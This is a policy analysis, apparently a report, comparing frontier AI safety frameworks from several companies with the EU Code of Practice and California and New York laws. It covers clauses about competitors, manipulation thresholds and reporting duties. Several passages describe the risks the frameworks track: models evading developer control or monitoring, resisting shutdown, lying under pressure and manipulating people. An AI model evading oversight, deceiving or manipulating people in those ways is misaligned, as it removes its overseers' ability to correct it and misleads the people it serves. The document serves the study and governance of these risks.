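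As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic broadened the exception in version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024. The full wording appears in a footnote to version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The exception no longer required the other developer to be a bad actor. It covered any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because its contribution to the risk would be small. If it did, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

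Suppose a rival releases an unprotected model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and Anthropic has a new model that can do the same. Anthropic's 2023 policy would have required the full set of ASL-3 measures anyway. Under the 2024 footnote, Anthropic could argue that releasing its model with weaker protections would add little danger, because an attacker already has the rival's model.

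### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind released version 2.0 of its framework on 4 February 2025, less than four months after Anthropic's footnote. The company called safety a global public good and described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote that its own adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It didn't say how many rivals would have to fall short, how it would find out, or whether it would tell the public. Google DeepMind had removed the sentence from that passage by the time it published version 3.0 in September 2025, but it still argued that its safeguards would protect society only if others provided similar protection.

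OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, is the most detailed of the three. It applies if another developer builds or releases a model at the High or Critical level without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" this. It may then lower its requirements for that type of danger, but only if it judges that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledges the change, and stays more protective than the other developer. It must also share information to support its claim to be more protective. OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, summarises these conditions.

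When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it also considers the existing risk from other companies' models and any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. OpenAI did not commit to giving public notice of this step or to keeping its safeguards stronger than its rivals'. In principle, it could approve weaker safeguards for a new model partly because of a competitor's release, without using the adjustment clause.

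By April 2026 Google DeepMind had a similar rule in version 3.1 of its framework. When it judges whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. DeepMind may also judge its security for a model's weights adequate if it matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models. The framework doesn't list other companies' safeguards as a consideration for deploying a model that could greatly speed up AI research, but they can still count when DeepMind judges that model's security.

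Amazon, Meta and Microsoft's thresholds can have a similar effect because they measure a model's help against whatever else is available. If that includes rivals' models, a company that releases a model without safeguards raises the baseline for the others, and their next models may not reach the threshold. Meta's threshold is especially sensitive to this because it applies only if a model would uniquely enable an attack, and a model can't do that if a competitor's would work just as well. By contrast, xAI's limit on how often its model answers forbidden questions about biology and chemistry is a fixed number, so it doesn't change when rivals release new models.

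### Matching better safeguards

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its footnote with an arrangement that Williams and Freund describe as a new starting point. Previously Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors lagged behind. Now it starts from less demanding safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead.

Appendix A to version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives three scenarios. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as models that can compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

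- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and must delay development and deployment until it does or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It must then match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary.
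- Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. It must then make a significant effort to match the result, but it doesn't have to delay anything.

The third scenario can already arise with today's models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. If Anthropic had strong evidence that this monitoring was much better than its own, and could run it with about the same overhead, Anthropic would have to try to match it. The undertaking wouldn't apply if the overhead on Anthropic's systems were 60 per cent.

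The second scenario requires every relevant competitor to be careful, so a single careless one can remove the duty to delay. If four competitors could show they had contained the risk and a fifth couldn't, Appendix A wouldn't require Anthropic to delay until it matched the four.

The new starting point matters most when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing. Anthropic wrote in Appendix A that it would often lack the information to know whether a scenario applied. A company unsure about its rivals would have had little basis for lowering its safeguards under the 2024 footnote, but in the appendix's first two scenarios such a company has no duty to raise them.

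Anthropic promised to maintain at least its ASL-3 protections against its models helping with known chemical and biological weapons, whatever competitors do. It also added a procedure for cases where it considers industry-wide risk high but goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks. In its Risk Report, a regular public assessment of its models, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with theirs, explain any benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report, but if the reasoning about rivals plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on its policy, must both approve it.

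Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) keeps the commitments about competitors but redefines a highly capable model. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress.

### How closely the clauses match

The table compares the provisions that let a company do less because of its rivals.

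| Document | Trigger | Evidence required | Public notice | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0, September 2023 | A bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | A "compelling case" | The case for loosening, as far as possible | None stated |
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | A rival at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards | None specified | The overall risk from AI, including Anthropic's | None stated |
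| Google DeepMind 2.0, February 2025 | Others don't adopt similar protocols | None specified | None specified | None stated |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | A rival's High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | The adjustment itself | More protective than the rival |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | High industry-wide risk, and a case for proceeding that relies partly on rivals' risks | Comparison with rivals' models and safeguards | A Risk Report, with redactions | ASL-3 protections for known chemical and biological weapons |
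| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | Similar public models with few safeguards | DeepMind's overall judgement | None specified | Remaining risk that DeepMind finds acceptable |

OpenAI's adjustment clause most closely resembles Anthropic's 2024 footnote. Both allow the company to lower its requirements if a rival reaches one of the company's own thresholds without equivalent protection, provided the company makes a public acknowledgment. OpenAI's drafters had very likely read the footnote, since they cited Anthropic's updated policy as a parallel for their own safety reports.

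The details hardly match, though. Anthropic could act when a rival was about to cross a threshold, while OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has crossed one. Only Anthropic promised to press for regulation, and only OpenAI promised to stay ahead of the rival. Anthropic would admit the danger, while OpenAI would admit that it had lowered its requirements. Both companies used the phrase "race to the bottom", but so do many people who write about regulation. OpenAI may well have taken the idea from Anthropic, but it seems to have worked out the terms for itself.

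The evidence that DeepMind's 2025 sentence came from Anthropic is weaker. DeepMind linked to Anthropic's policy among its sources, but the two passages share only the general idea that one company's restraint achieves less if others don't join in. METR had advised both companies and could also have passed that idea on.

Two later similarities are closer, and in one of them Anthropic may have borrowed from DeepMind. In February 2025 DeepMind recommended level 4 on RAND's security scale, which is meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights, for models that could fully automate AI research. It stressed that the whole field would have to adopt this level. A year later Anthropic recommended roughly the same level for much the same ability, but as a measure for the whole industry that it wouldn't commit to following alone. Anthropic could easily have read DeepMind's version, but it may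 also have reached this position independently, because this security is expensive and any company that worked out the cost would want its rivals to pay it too.

The other close match is between OpenAI's ordinary safety review and DeepMind's 2026 rule. Both companies consider rivals' capabilities together with rivals' safeguards, as one of several factors in judging the remaining risk. OpenAI published its version a year earlier, and version 3.1 of DeepMind's framework linked to OpenAI's announcement. Borrowing is plausible, but two companies trying to assess how much danger a release would add could easily have chosen the same factor independently.

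### The same competition

All three companies face the same competitors, so each might have written a clause about competitors' actions independently. In its first framework, Anthropic expressed concern about a reckless rival before any other company had a framework to copy.

The way the companies measure risk gives them another common reason to include these clauses. Anthropic and OpenAI use fixed baselines in their biological thresholds, and DeepMind's version 2.0 compared a model's help with using no generative AI. A rival's new model doesn't change these baselines, so a company that wants to take it into account needs a separate rule. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft can account for it through their moving baselines. Since Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had the same gap in their methods, they might well have filled it in similar ways.

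Competition alone explains the dates less well. OpenAI already had serious rivals when it published its first framework in December 2023, but it listed its approach to their releases among the changes in version 2. Perhaps Anthropic's footnote had made such a clause seem more acceptable by then, or the question may have become practical because models were getting closer to the thresholds. The wording gives no reason to prefer copying as an explanation, so shared competition better explains the clauses as a whole, though Anthropic's footnote likely had some influence on OpenAI's.

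### Would standards fall together?

The clauses could lower safeguards across the industry even if every company followed them. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause the day after the company published it, and asked Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, for his view.

Three companies might have safeguards that block 99, 95 and 90 per cent of dangerous requests, while a newcomer's block only 50. Under a rule like OpenAI's lower limit, each of the three could drop to 51 per cent and still be more protective than the newcomer. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase should prevent some of this. But each company would judge only its own change, and several changes that each seem negligible can add up, as in the Forum's "risk creep".

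The companies reply that one developer's restraint may not reduce the total risk. Part of their argument is that blocking a misuse request prevents little harm if the attacker can already get the same help from another company's unprotected model. This is convincing only while the two models are about equally useful to the attacker and the unprotected one stays available. If the unprotected model's developer later adds safeguards, the company that relaxed its own becomes the weak point. Neither Anthropic's 2024 footnote nor OpenAI's clause commits the company to restore its safeguards when that happens.

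The other part concerns who leads the field. Anthropic predicted in February 2026 that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would "set the pace" and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen, and it kept that sentence in the July version.

Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but they doubt parts of Anthropic's response. They argue that a company with an escape clause has an incentive to claim that it adds little risk even when it adds a lot. They also think a pause could have been a credible signal of danger and pushed others to act. If so, a company that stops alone may reduce total risk by changing what its rivals and governments do, and a calculation based on rivals' current behaviour would leave out that effect. They add that if Anthropic believes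 only collective action will work, it should push harder for regulation.

They were more positive about Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards, which they said supports a "race to the top", and they encouraged other companies to copy it. Google DeepMind revised its framework two months after Anthropic made the promise. The revised framework's rules for accepting risk let DeepMind count its security as adequate when it matches what others apply to similar models, but don't require the company to catch up when a rival does better.

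## The EU Code of Practice and the threshold for harmful manipulation

Companies chose whether to write clauses about competitors, but those that offer their most advanced models in the European Union have less choice about which dangers to assess. The EU AI Act requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are specific to the most capable models and could spread widely through the EU market. The EU Code of Practice sets out one way to do this. Companies that sign the Code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act, while companies that don't sign have to show this by other means.

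The Code dates from 10 July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Only the safety and security chapter, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, resembles companies' frameworks, and it applies only to the most advanced models.

### What signatories agree to do

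The safety chapter has ten commitments, down from sixteen in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March. A signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, the Code's name for a frontier safety framework, and notifies the European AI Office. Before releasing a model in the EU, it identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the steps. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the company must continue until every risk it has identified is acceptable.

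Measure 4.1 of the Code covers thresholds, under the name "systemic risk tiers". A company defines the tiers for each risk by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. If tiers don't suit a particular risk, the company may use other criteria, but not for the four risks listed in Appendix 1.4:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
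- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting what people believe or do, by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers

To test for manipulation, a company might ask people to discuss an investment with its model and count how many then make a bad choice, compared with people who only read a leaflet. It could set one tier at 10 extra bad choices per hundred people and another at 25. A model that causes 14 reaches the lower tier and needs the safeguards the company has specified for that tier. The Code also requires a safety margin, in case the tests understate what the model can do. With a margin of 5, the company would treat a model that causes 20 as if it had reached the upper tier.

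Companies still choose their own tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable, as they did under the Seoul commitments. No official body had to read the frameworks they wrote after Seoul, but under the Code a company must send the AI Office a report on each model before releasing it, explaining why the risks are acceptable and what would change that judgement. The report includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report every six months.

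### Signatories and dates

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission later listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. G42, Magic, Meta, Naver and Nvidia have frameworks but aren't on the list. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have models advanced enough for it to apply, so many signatories probably don't need to follow it.

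The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). From that date it could demand information, get access to models or order a recall. For models released before the rules took effect, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

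According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office accepted that signatories might need time to implement every measure. Signatories have since set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. Like the Frontier Model Forum, the taskforce lets companies learn how their rivals interpret the same requirement.

### What the drafters owed to companies

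The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety chapter wrote that they revised it over several rounds using feedback from AI companies, civil society and independent experts. They didn't say which provisions came from which company, but several probably have a precedent in a company's framework or in the Forum's guidance.

| Provision in the Code | Earlier version |
|---|---|
| A report on each model's capabilities and safeguards | Anthropic's and OpenAI's Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports |
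| Lighter requirements if a model scores no higher than an older, safe one on quick benchmarks | The Forum's testing report of April 2025 |
| Testers who can get as much out of a model as the people likely to misuse it | Anthropic's October 2024 rule about "realistic attackers" |
| A safety margin for gains in ability after a test | Anthropic's buffer of 2023 |
| No security requirements for a model weaker than one that anyone can download | Companies' arguments in early 2025 that such a model adds little risk |

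The drafters clearly built on what companies were already doing, although some of these ideas may have reached them through METR or the UK paper of 2023, and the last could have occurred to anyone who thought about stolen weights. The Code's glossary defines "best practice" as whatever the developers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. When Anthropic announced on 21 July 2025 that it would sign, it said the Code's requirements fitted its own Responsible Scaling Policy, according to CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

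A signatory's framework must also be "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. In principle, this requirement could spread one company's innovation to the others. For example, if Anthropic found a much better way to test for sabotage, the AI Office could ask why OpenAI's framework had nothing similar, and OpenAI might adopt Anthropic's method in response.

The drafters also went further than companies had. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that the Code requires an estimate of the risk itself, whereas companies typically measured only what a model could do. Signatories must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. Neither Google DeepMind's version 3.0 nor OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework contains such a forecast. Either company may have given one to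 the AI Office privately, since the Code requires signatories to publish only a summary of their framework, and only if this helps assess or reduce risk.

### What companies took from the Code

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 partly to serve as that public summary, so it draws on the Code openly. Its definitions of the cyber and weapons risks follow the Code's Appendix 1.4 almost word for word. Its list of security measures uses the last four of the Code's five security headings in the same order, changing only "parameters" to "weights" in one.

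Google DeepMind's borrowing from the Code is less obvious. In version 3.0 of its framework, published on 22 September 2025, it again listed its influences in a footnote and didn't mention the Code, but several passages match the Code too closely to be a coincidence.

| Subject | Code, July 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Why a company might reassess a model | "the justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" no longer holds | "the justification for why the risks stemming from the model are acceptable" no longer holds |
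| How safeguards can fail | "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" | "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" |
| Security | "Hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters" | "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters" |

DeepMind also promised to assess whether its framework was suitable for managing "systemic risk", the Act's legal term. Google had signed the Code only weeks earlier, and these phrases deal with the particular duties it had just accepted, so DeepMind's drafters probably took them from the Code. If so, the footnote left out one of the most important sources for the new version. A few of the phrases could instead have started at Google, because companies had given feedback on the Code's drafts.

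### Why Google DeepMind added manipulation

OpenAI dropped its persuasion category in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025. Three months later, the final Code listed harmful manipulation as one of its four named risks. The drafters may have taken the idea from OpenAI's original category, although they credited only unspecified "international approaches" for the list.

DeepMind added its threshold for harmful manipulation in version 3.0, just over ten weeks after the final Code came out. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations over the course of interactions with people, and could reasonably be expected to add to severe harm as a result. DeepMind called the threshold exploratory and recommended only level 2 on RAND's security scale. It reasoned that manipulation causes harm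 more slowly than some other kinds of misuse and that society has ways to defend itself.

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the threshold for DeepMind in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* and didn't mention the Code. They wrote that the threshold built on DeepMind's own research into how generative AI manipulates people. The company continued that research after publishing the threshold. In an experiment described the following March (Google DeepMind, 2026), researchers recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. One group used no AI, one used a model that the researchers had steered explicitly, and one used a model that they had steered less directly. The researchers then measured participants' attitudes again, along with their behaviour. The experiment was designed to measure how often a model tries to manipulate people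 and how well it succeeds.

DeepMind therefore had its own reason to add the threshold. Anthropic had also studied how persuasive language models are, and METR's sample policy lists that study among possible tests for manipulation. But version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which was in force when the Code came out, had no threshold for manipulation. So a company could research the subject for some time without adding it to its framework.

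The Code explains the timing better. DeepMind used the Code's name for the risk, "harmful manipulation", rather than OpenAI's "persuasion". DeepMind's threshold also combines beliefs, behaviour, high stakes and repeated interaction, as the Code's definition does. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) highlighted two changes in version 3.0, the manipulation threshold and the greater attention to models that resist human control. Both correspond to risks in Appendix 1.4. Flynn and colleagues warned that models might interfere with people's ability to "direct, modify or shut down" them, using the same three verbs, in the same order, that the drafters had used to define loss of control.

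Despite the shared wording, DeepMind might have included manipulation even without the Code. It may already have planned a threshold and used the Code's language because it was rewriting its framework anyway. It could also have started work on the threshold before July, since companies had been commenting on drafts of the Code for months. Still, the Code probably determined when the threshold appeared and what DeepMind called it, while DeepMind's research contributed to its content.

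### Did the other signatories follow?

If the Code led DeepMind to add manipulation, it should have had a similar effect on other signatories. OpenAI is the best test case because it maintains one framework for regulators and another for its own purposes. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risk categories in the Frontier Governance Framework, but it isn't a tracked category in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. Marchetti reports in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* that critics noticed this inconsistency. OpenAI had the same models and researchers in both cases, but included the risk only where the Code called for it. If it had changed its mind about the danger, it could have put manipulation back into the Preparedness Framework too.

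OpenAI complied only in part, at least in public. It defined three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, even though Measure 4.1 requires at least one. OpenAI argued that monitoring a model after release may be a better defence than testing it beforehand, because many of the risks come from organised influence campaigns. A test might show that a model can write one persuasive post about an election, but it can't show that somebody is publishing such posts from a thousand accounts. A company might discover that by watching how people use the model. This is a reasonable argument for monitoring, but the Code doesn't allow a company to monitor instead of defining a tier.

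OpenAI published a caveat in place of a tier, and it closely resembles DeepMind's. DeepMind had written that its threshold was exploratory, "subject to further research, and may be substantially changed over time". Eight months later OpenAI also called its approach exploratory and used the same words, without the comma, about "this risk tier", though the passage contains no risk tier. OpenAI may have adapted DeepMind's sentence, which did follow a threshold, or it may have defined a tier in the fuller framework it keeps for the AI Office and cut it from the summary. Direct borrowing from DeepMind is the most likely explanation for the shared wording, because neither the Code nor METR's sample policy contains this caveat, but both companies could also have got it from a shared adviser or from discussions among signatories.

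The other signatories are harder to judge. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, announced in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), which is now meant to cover the EU's requirements too. Any response to the Code on manipulation would probably be there, so the lack of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is only weak evidence that it has not responded. Google has no second document, a choice that a GovAI researcher welcomed in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026). Having only one framework may be why DeepMind uses the Code's language in its main framework, while OpenAI uses it only in its legal one.

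The frameworks that Amazon and Microsoft published in February 2025, before signing the Code, didn't list manipulation among the main dangers. Mistral signed the full Code but had not published a framework as of June 2026. Signatories don't always have to publish even a summary, so some of these companies may have addressed manipulation in documents that only the AI Office has seen.

Companies that didn't sign the Code are a poor comparison group. Meta, for instance, still has to comply with the Act if it offers a sufficiently advanced model in the EU. Outside groups also judge non-signatories by the Code. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared the practices of eight companies, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, with the Code's rules on identifying risks.

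Even companies that accept manipulation as a serious risk have trouble defining a threshold for it. METR left the manipulation tier blank in its sample policy, although it wrote full tiers for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. DeepMind's manipulation threshold does not include a number. In April 2026, DeepMind added lower, early-warning levels for weapons and for models that might evade human control, but not for manipulation.

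## Reporting duties in California and New York

California made frontier safety frameworks compulsory less than three months after the EU Code was published. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). Most of it took effect on 1 January 2026, and some provisions follow on 1 January 2027 (National Law Review). The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

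### What a framework has to describe

A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. Section 22757.12, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*, lists ten subjects, and the company has to describe its approach to each:

1. building national and international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. defining thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing whether a model has reached them
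3. applying safeguards in response to those assessments
4. reviewing assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report
7. securing unreleased model weights
8. identifying critical safety incidents and responding to them
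9. internal governance to make sure that staff carry out these processes
10. managing risks from the company's own use of its models, including models that get round oversight

Unlike the Seoul commitments, SB 53 specifies the dangers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by committing a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition would not cover a model that swung an election with propaganda, although manipulation is one of the four risks named in the EU Code.

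### Duties beside the framework

The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

A developer must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card, which companies already tend to publish with a new model, is enough if it contains this information.

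Large developers send summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services instead of the public. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Anthropic's public Risk Reports cover some of the same topics. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to A&O Shearman's *California adopts landmark AI law*. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers or violations.

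Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

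### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to SB 53.

New York's amended act requires large developers to publish a framework much like the one California requires. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it can have influenced the 2026 documents only if companies prepared for it early.

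When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's amendments suggest that laws, like safety frameworks, can become similar because one legislature works from another's text.

### Fixed topics and free thresholds

Both laws let each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards, so the published frameworks should cover similar topics but differ in substance. As the law firm Davis Polk points out, SB 53 goes beyond disclosure by requiring large developers to carry out the practices their frameworks describe.

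It also gives companies a reason to be vague. Suppose company A promises three weeks of outside testing for every model, while company B writes that it "may" consult outside experts. If both release a model without any outside testing, only A has broken the law.

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to show how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It did so in a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. xAI (2025) followed with a framework dated 30 December, two days before the deadline. Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta revised their frameworks between February and April 2026, and Microsoft doesn't seem to have written a separate one for California. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, almost five months after the duty took effect, and presumably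 relied on its Preparedness Framework until then.

The table lists the headings of four documents beside the ten subjects. "None" means that a document has no separate heading for the subject, though its text may still cover it.

| Subject in SB 53 | OpenAI, May 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Standards | None | None | None | None |
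| 2. Thresholds | Risk tiers | Critical Capability Levels and Tracked Capability Levels | Thresholds | None |
| 3. Safeguards | Safety mitigations | Risk Mitigation | Safeguard Implementation | Safety mitigations |
| 4. Review before use | Systemic risk acceptance determination | Risk Acceptance Determination | Deployment Decisions | Systemic risk acceptance determination |
| 5. Third parties | Input from external experts | None | Public transparency and third-party review | None |
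| 6. Updates | Framework change management | Updates | None | None |
| 7. Weight security | Security risk management | Security Mitigations | Information Security | Security mitigations |
| 8. Incidents | Critical safety incident identification and response | None | None | Incident reporting |
| 9. Governance | Allocation of responsibility for risk management | Governance structure | Governance Approach | Governance |
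| 10. Internal use | None | None | None | None |

OpenAI has headings for eight of the ten subjects, Google DeepMind for six, and xAI for six in December and five in June. Safeguards, review, weight security and governance have headings in every document, and companies had been writing about all four before SB 53 existed.

The most similar contents pages follow the EU's Code more closely than California's law. OpenAI's document and xAI's June version both cover identifying systemic risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable and applying "safety mitigations", in the Code's order and mostly in its vocabulary. xAI wrote its December version expressly to comply with California's SB 53, but organised it differently, around malicious use and loss of control. It could use its own outline because the law requires companies to cover ten subjects but doesn't prescribe how to organise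 the document.

The lists of dangers also vary with the law. Anthropic announced that its compliance framework covered cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. Meta's April 2026 revision, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. Both lists are close to California's, and neither includes manipulation. xAI's December version had no manipulation category either, but xAI added one in the June version and credited the Code.

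OpenAI combined the two laws in a single definition. The definition uses the Code's description of loss of control and adds evading the developer's or user's controls, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Both additions come from SB 53.

### Thresholds still differ

The substance varies as much as the law's design would suggest. Cyberattacks and loss of control show this well, because SB 53 covers both.

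| Document | Threshold for cyberattacks | Threshold for loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2026 (highest tier) | Builds working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control |
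| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Is aware and stealthy enough that DeepMind can't rule out its undermining human control |
| xAI, December 2025 | None | Lies in at least half of the cases on a test of honesty under pressure |
| xAI, June 2026 | None stated | None stated |

xAI's December limit measured how a model behaves, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind ask what it is able to do. A model that lied in 45 of 100 test cases would have been fit for release under xAI's limit. The same result would tell OpenAI little, because its top tier depends on whether a model can hide what it is doing from people who are watching for it.

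In December, xAI wrote that its models were still less capable at cyberattacks than a human professional, and that it relied on training them to refuse. Six months later, it wrote that frontier models could already give "meaningful uplift" in developing exploits and running attacks. It added stricter testing and monitoring but still set no threshold.

Companies that use SB 53's numbers don't all use them in the same way. OpenAI's document refers to more than 50 deaths, whereas the law counts deaths and serious injuries together. Google DeepMind gives no figures, but its new Tracked Capability Levels are for harm that is "significant but not severe". California's threshold for a catastrophe is far lower than the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's voluntary framework. DeepMind may therefore have needed a lower level to cover what the law covers, though it didn't give that reason.

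### Sentences that xAI shares with its rivals

xAI (2026) supplies some of the clearest evidence of copying in any framework. Its June version has several sentences in common with OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which had come out a month earlier. One of them is about accepting the risk that remains after safeguards, and in it both companies write that "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI has such tiers and prints them. xAI's document doesn't contain any.

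Other passages in xAI's document match Google DeepMind's framework of April 2026. Both companies describe their documents as "our current understanding and approach of how severe frontier AI risks" may arise and be dealt with, and two drafters are unlikely to have come up with such an awkward phrase separately. xAI also defines harmful manipulation in exactly the same words as DeepMind. xAI credits the EU Code for the terminology in a footnote, but only the name of the risk comes from the Code, which defines it differently.

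xAI names neither company as a source. A law firm or another adviser could have passed the wording on, and METR's sample framework, which mainly follows the Code, could account for some of the outline. But the reference to missing tiers is easiest to explain if somebody took a finished document and adapted it in a hurry.

The timing suggests that outside pressure probably encouraged xAI to borrow directly. As a signatory of the Code's safety chapter, xAI could face EU enforcement from 2 August, five weeks after its new version took effect. A company that has to describe its approach to a long list of legal topics by a set date can save a lot of work by starting from a rival's text.

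### Two documents or one

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a voluntary framework separate from the one they wrote for regulators. Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would still reflect what it thinks best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law.

Anthropic's voluntary policy has developed separately from its legal document. The main headings of version 3.0, from February 2026, are industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, Risk Reports and governance, followed by an appendix on competitors. Only governance corresponds directly to one of California's ten subjects. Anthropic issued four more versions by July, so having a legal document did not stop it from revising the voluntary one.

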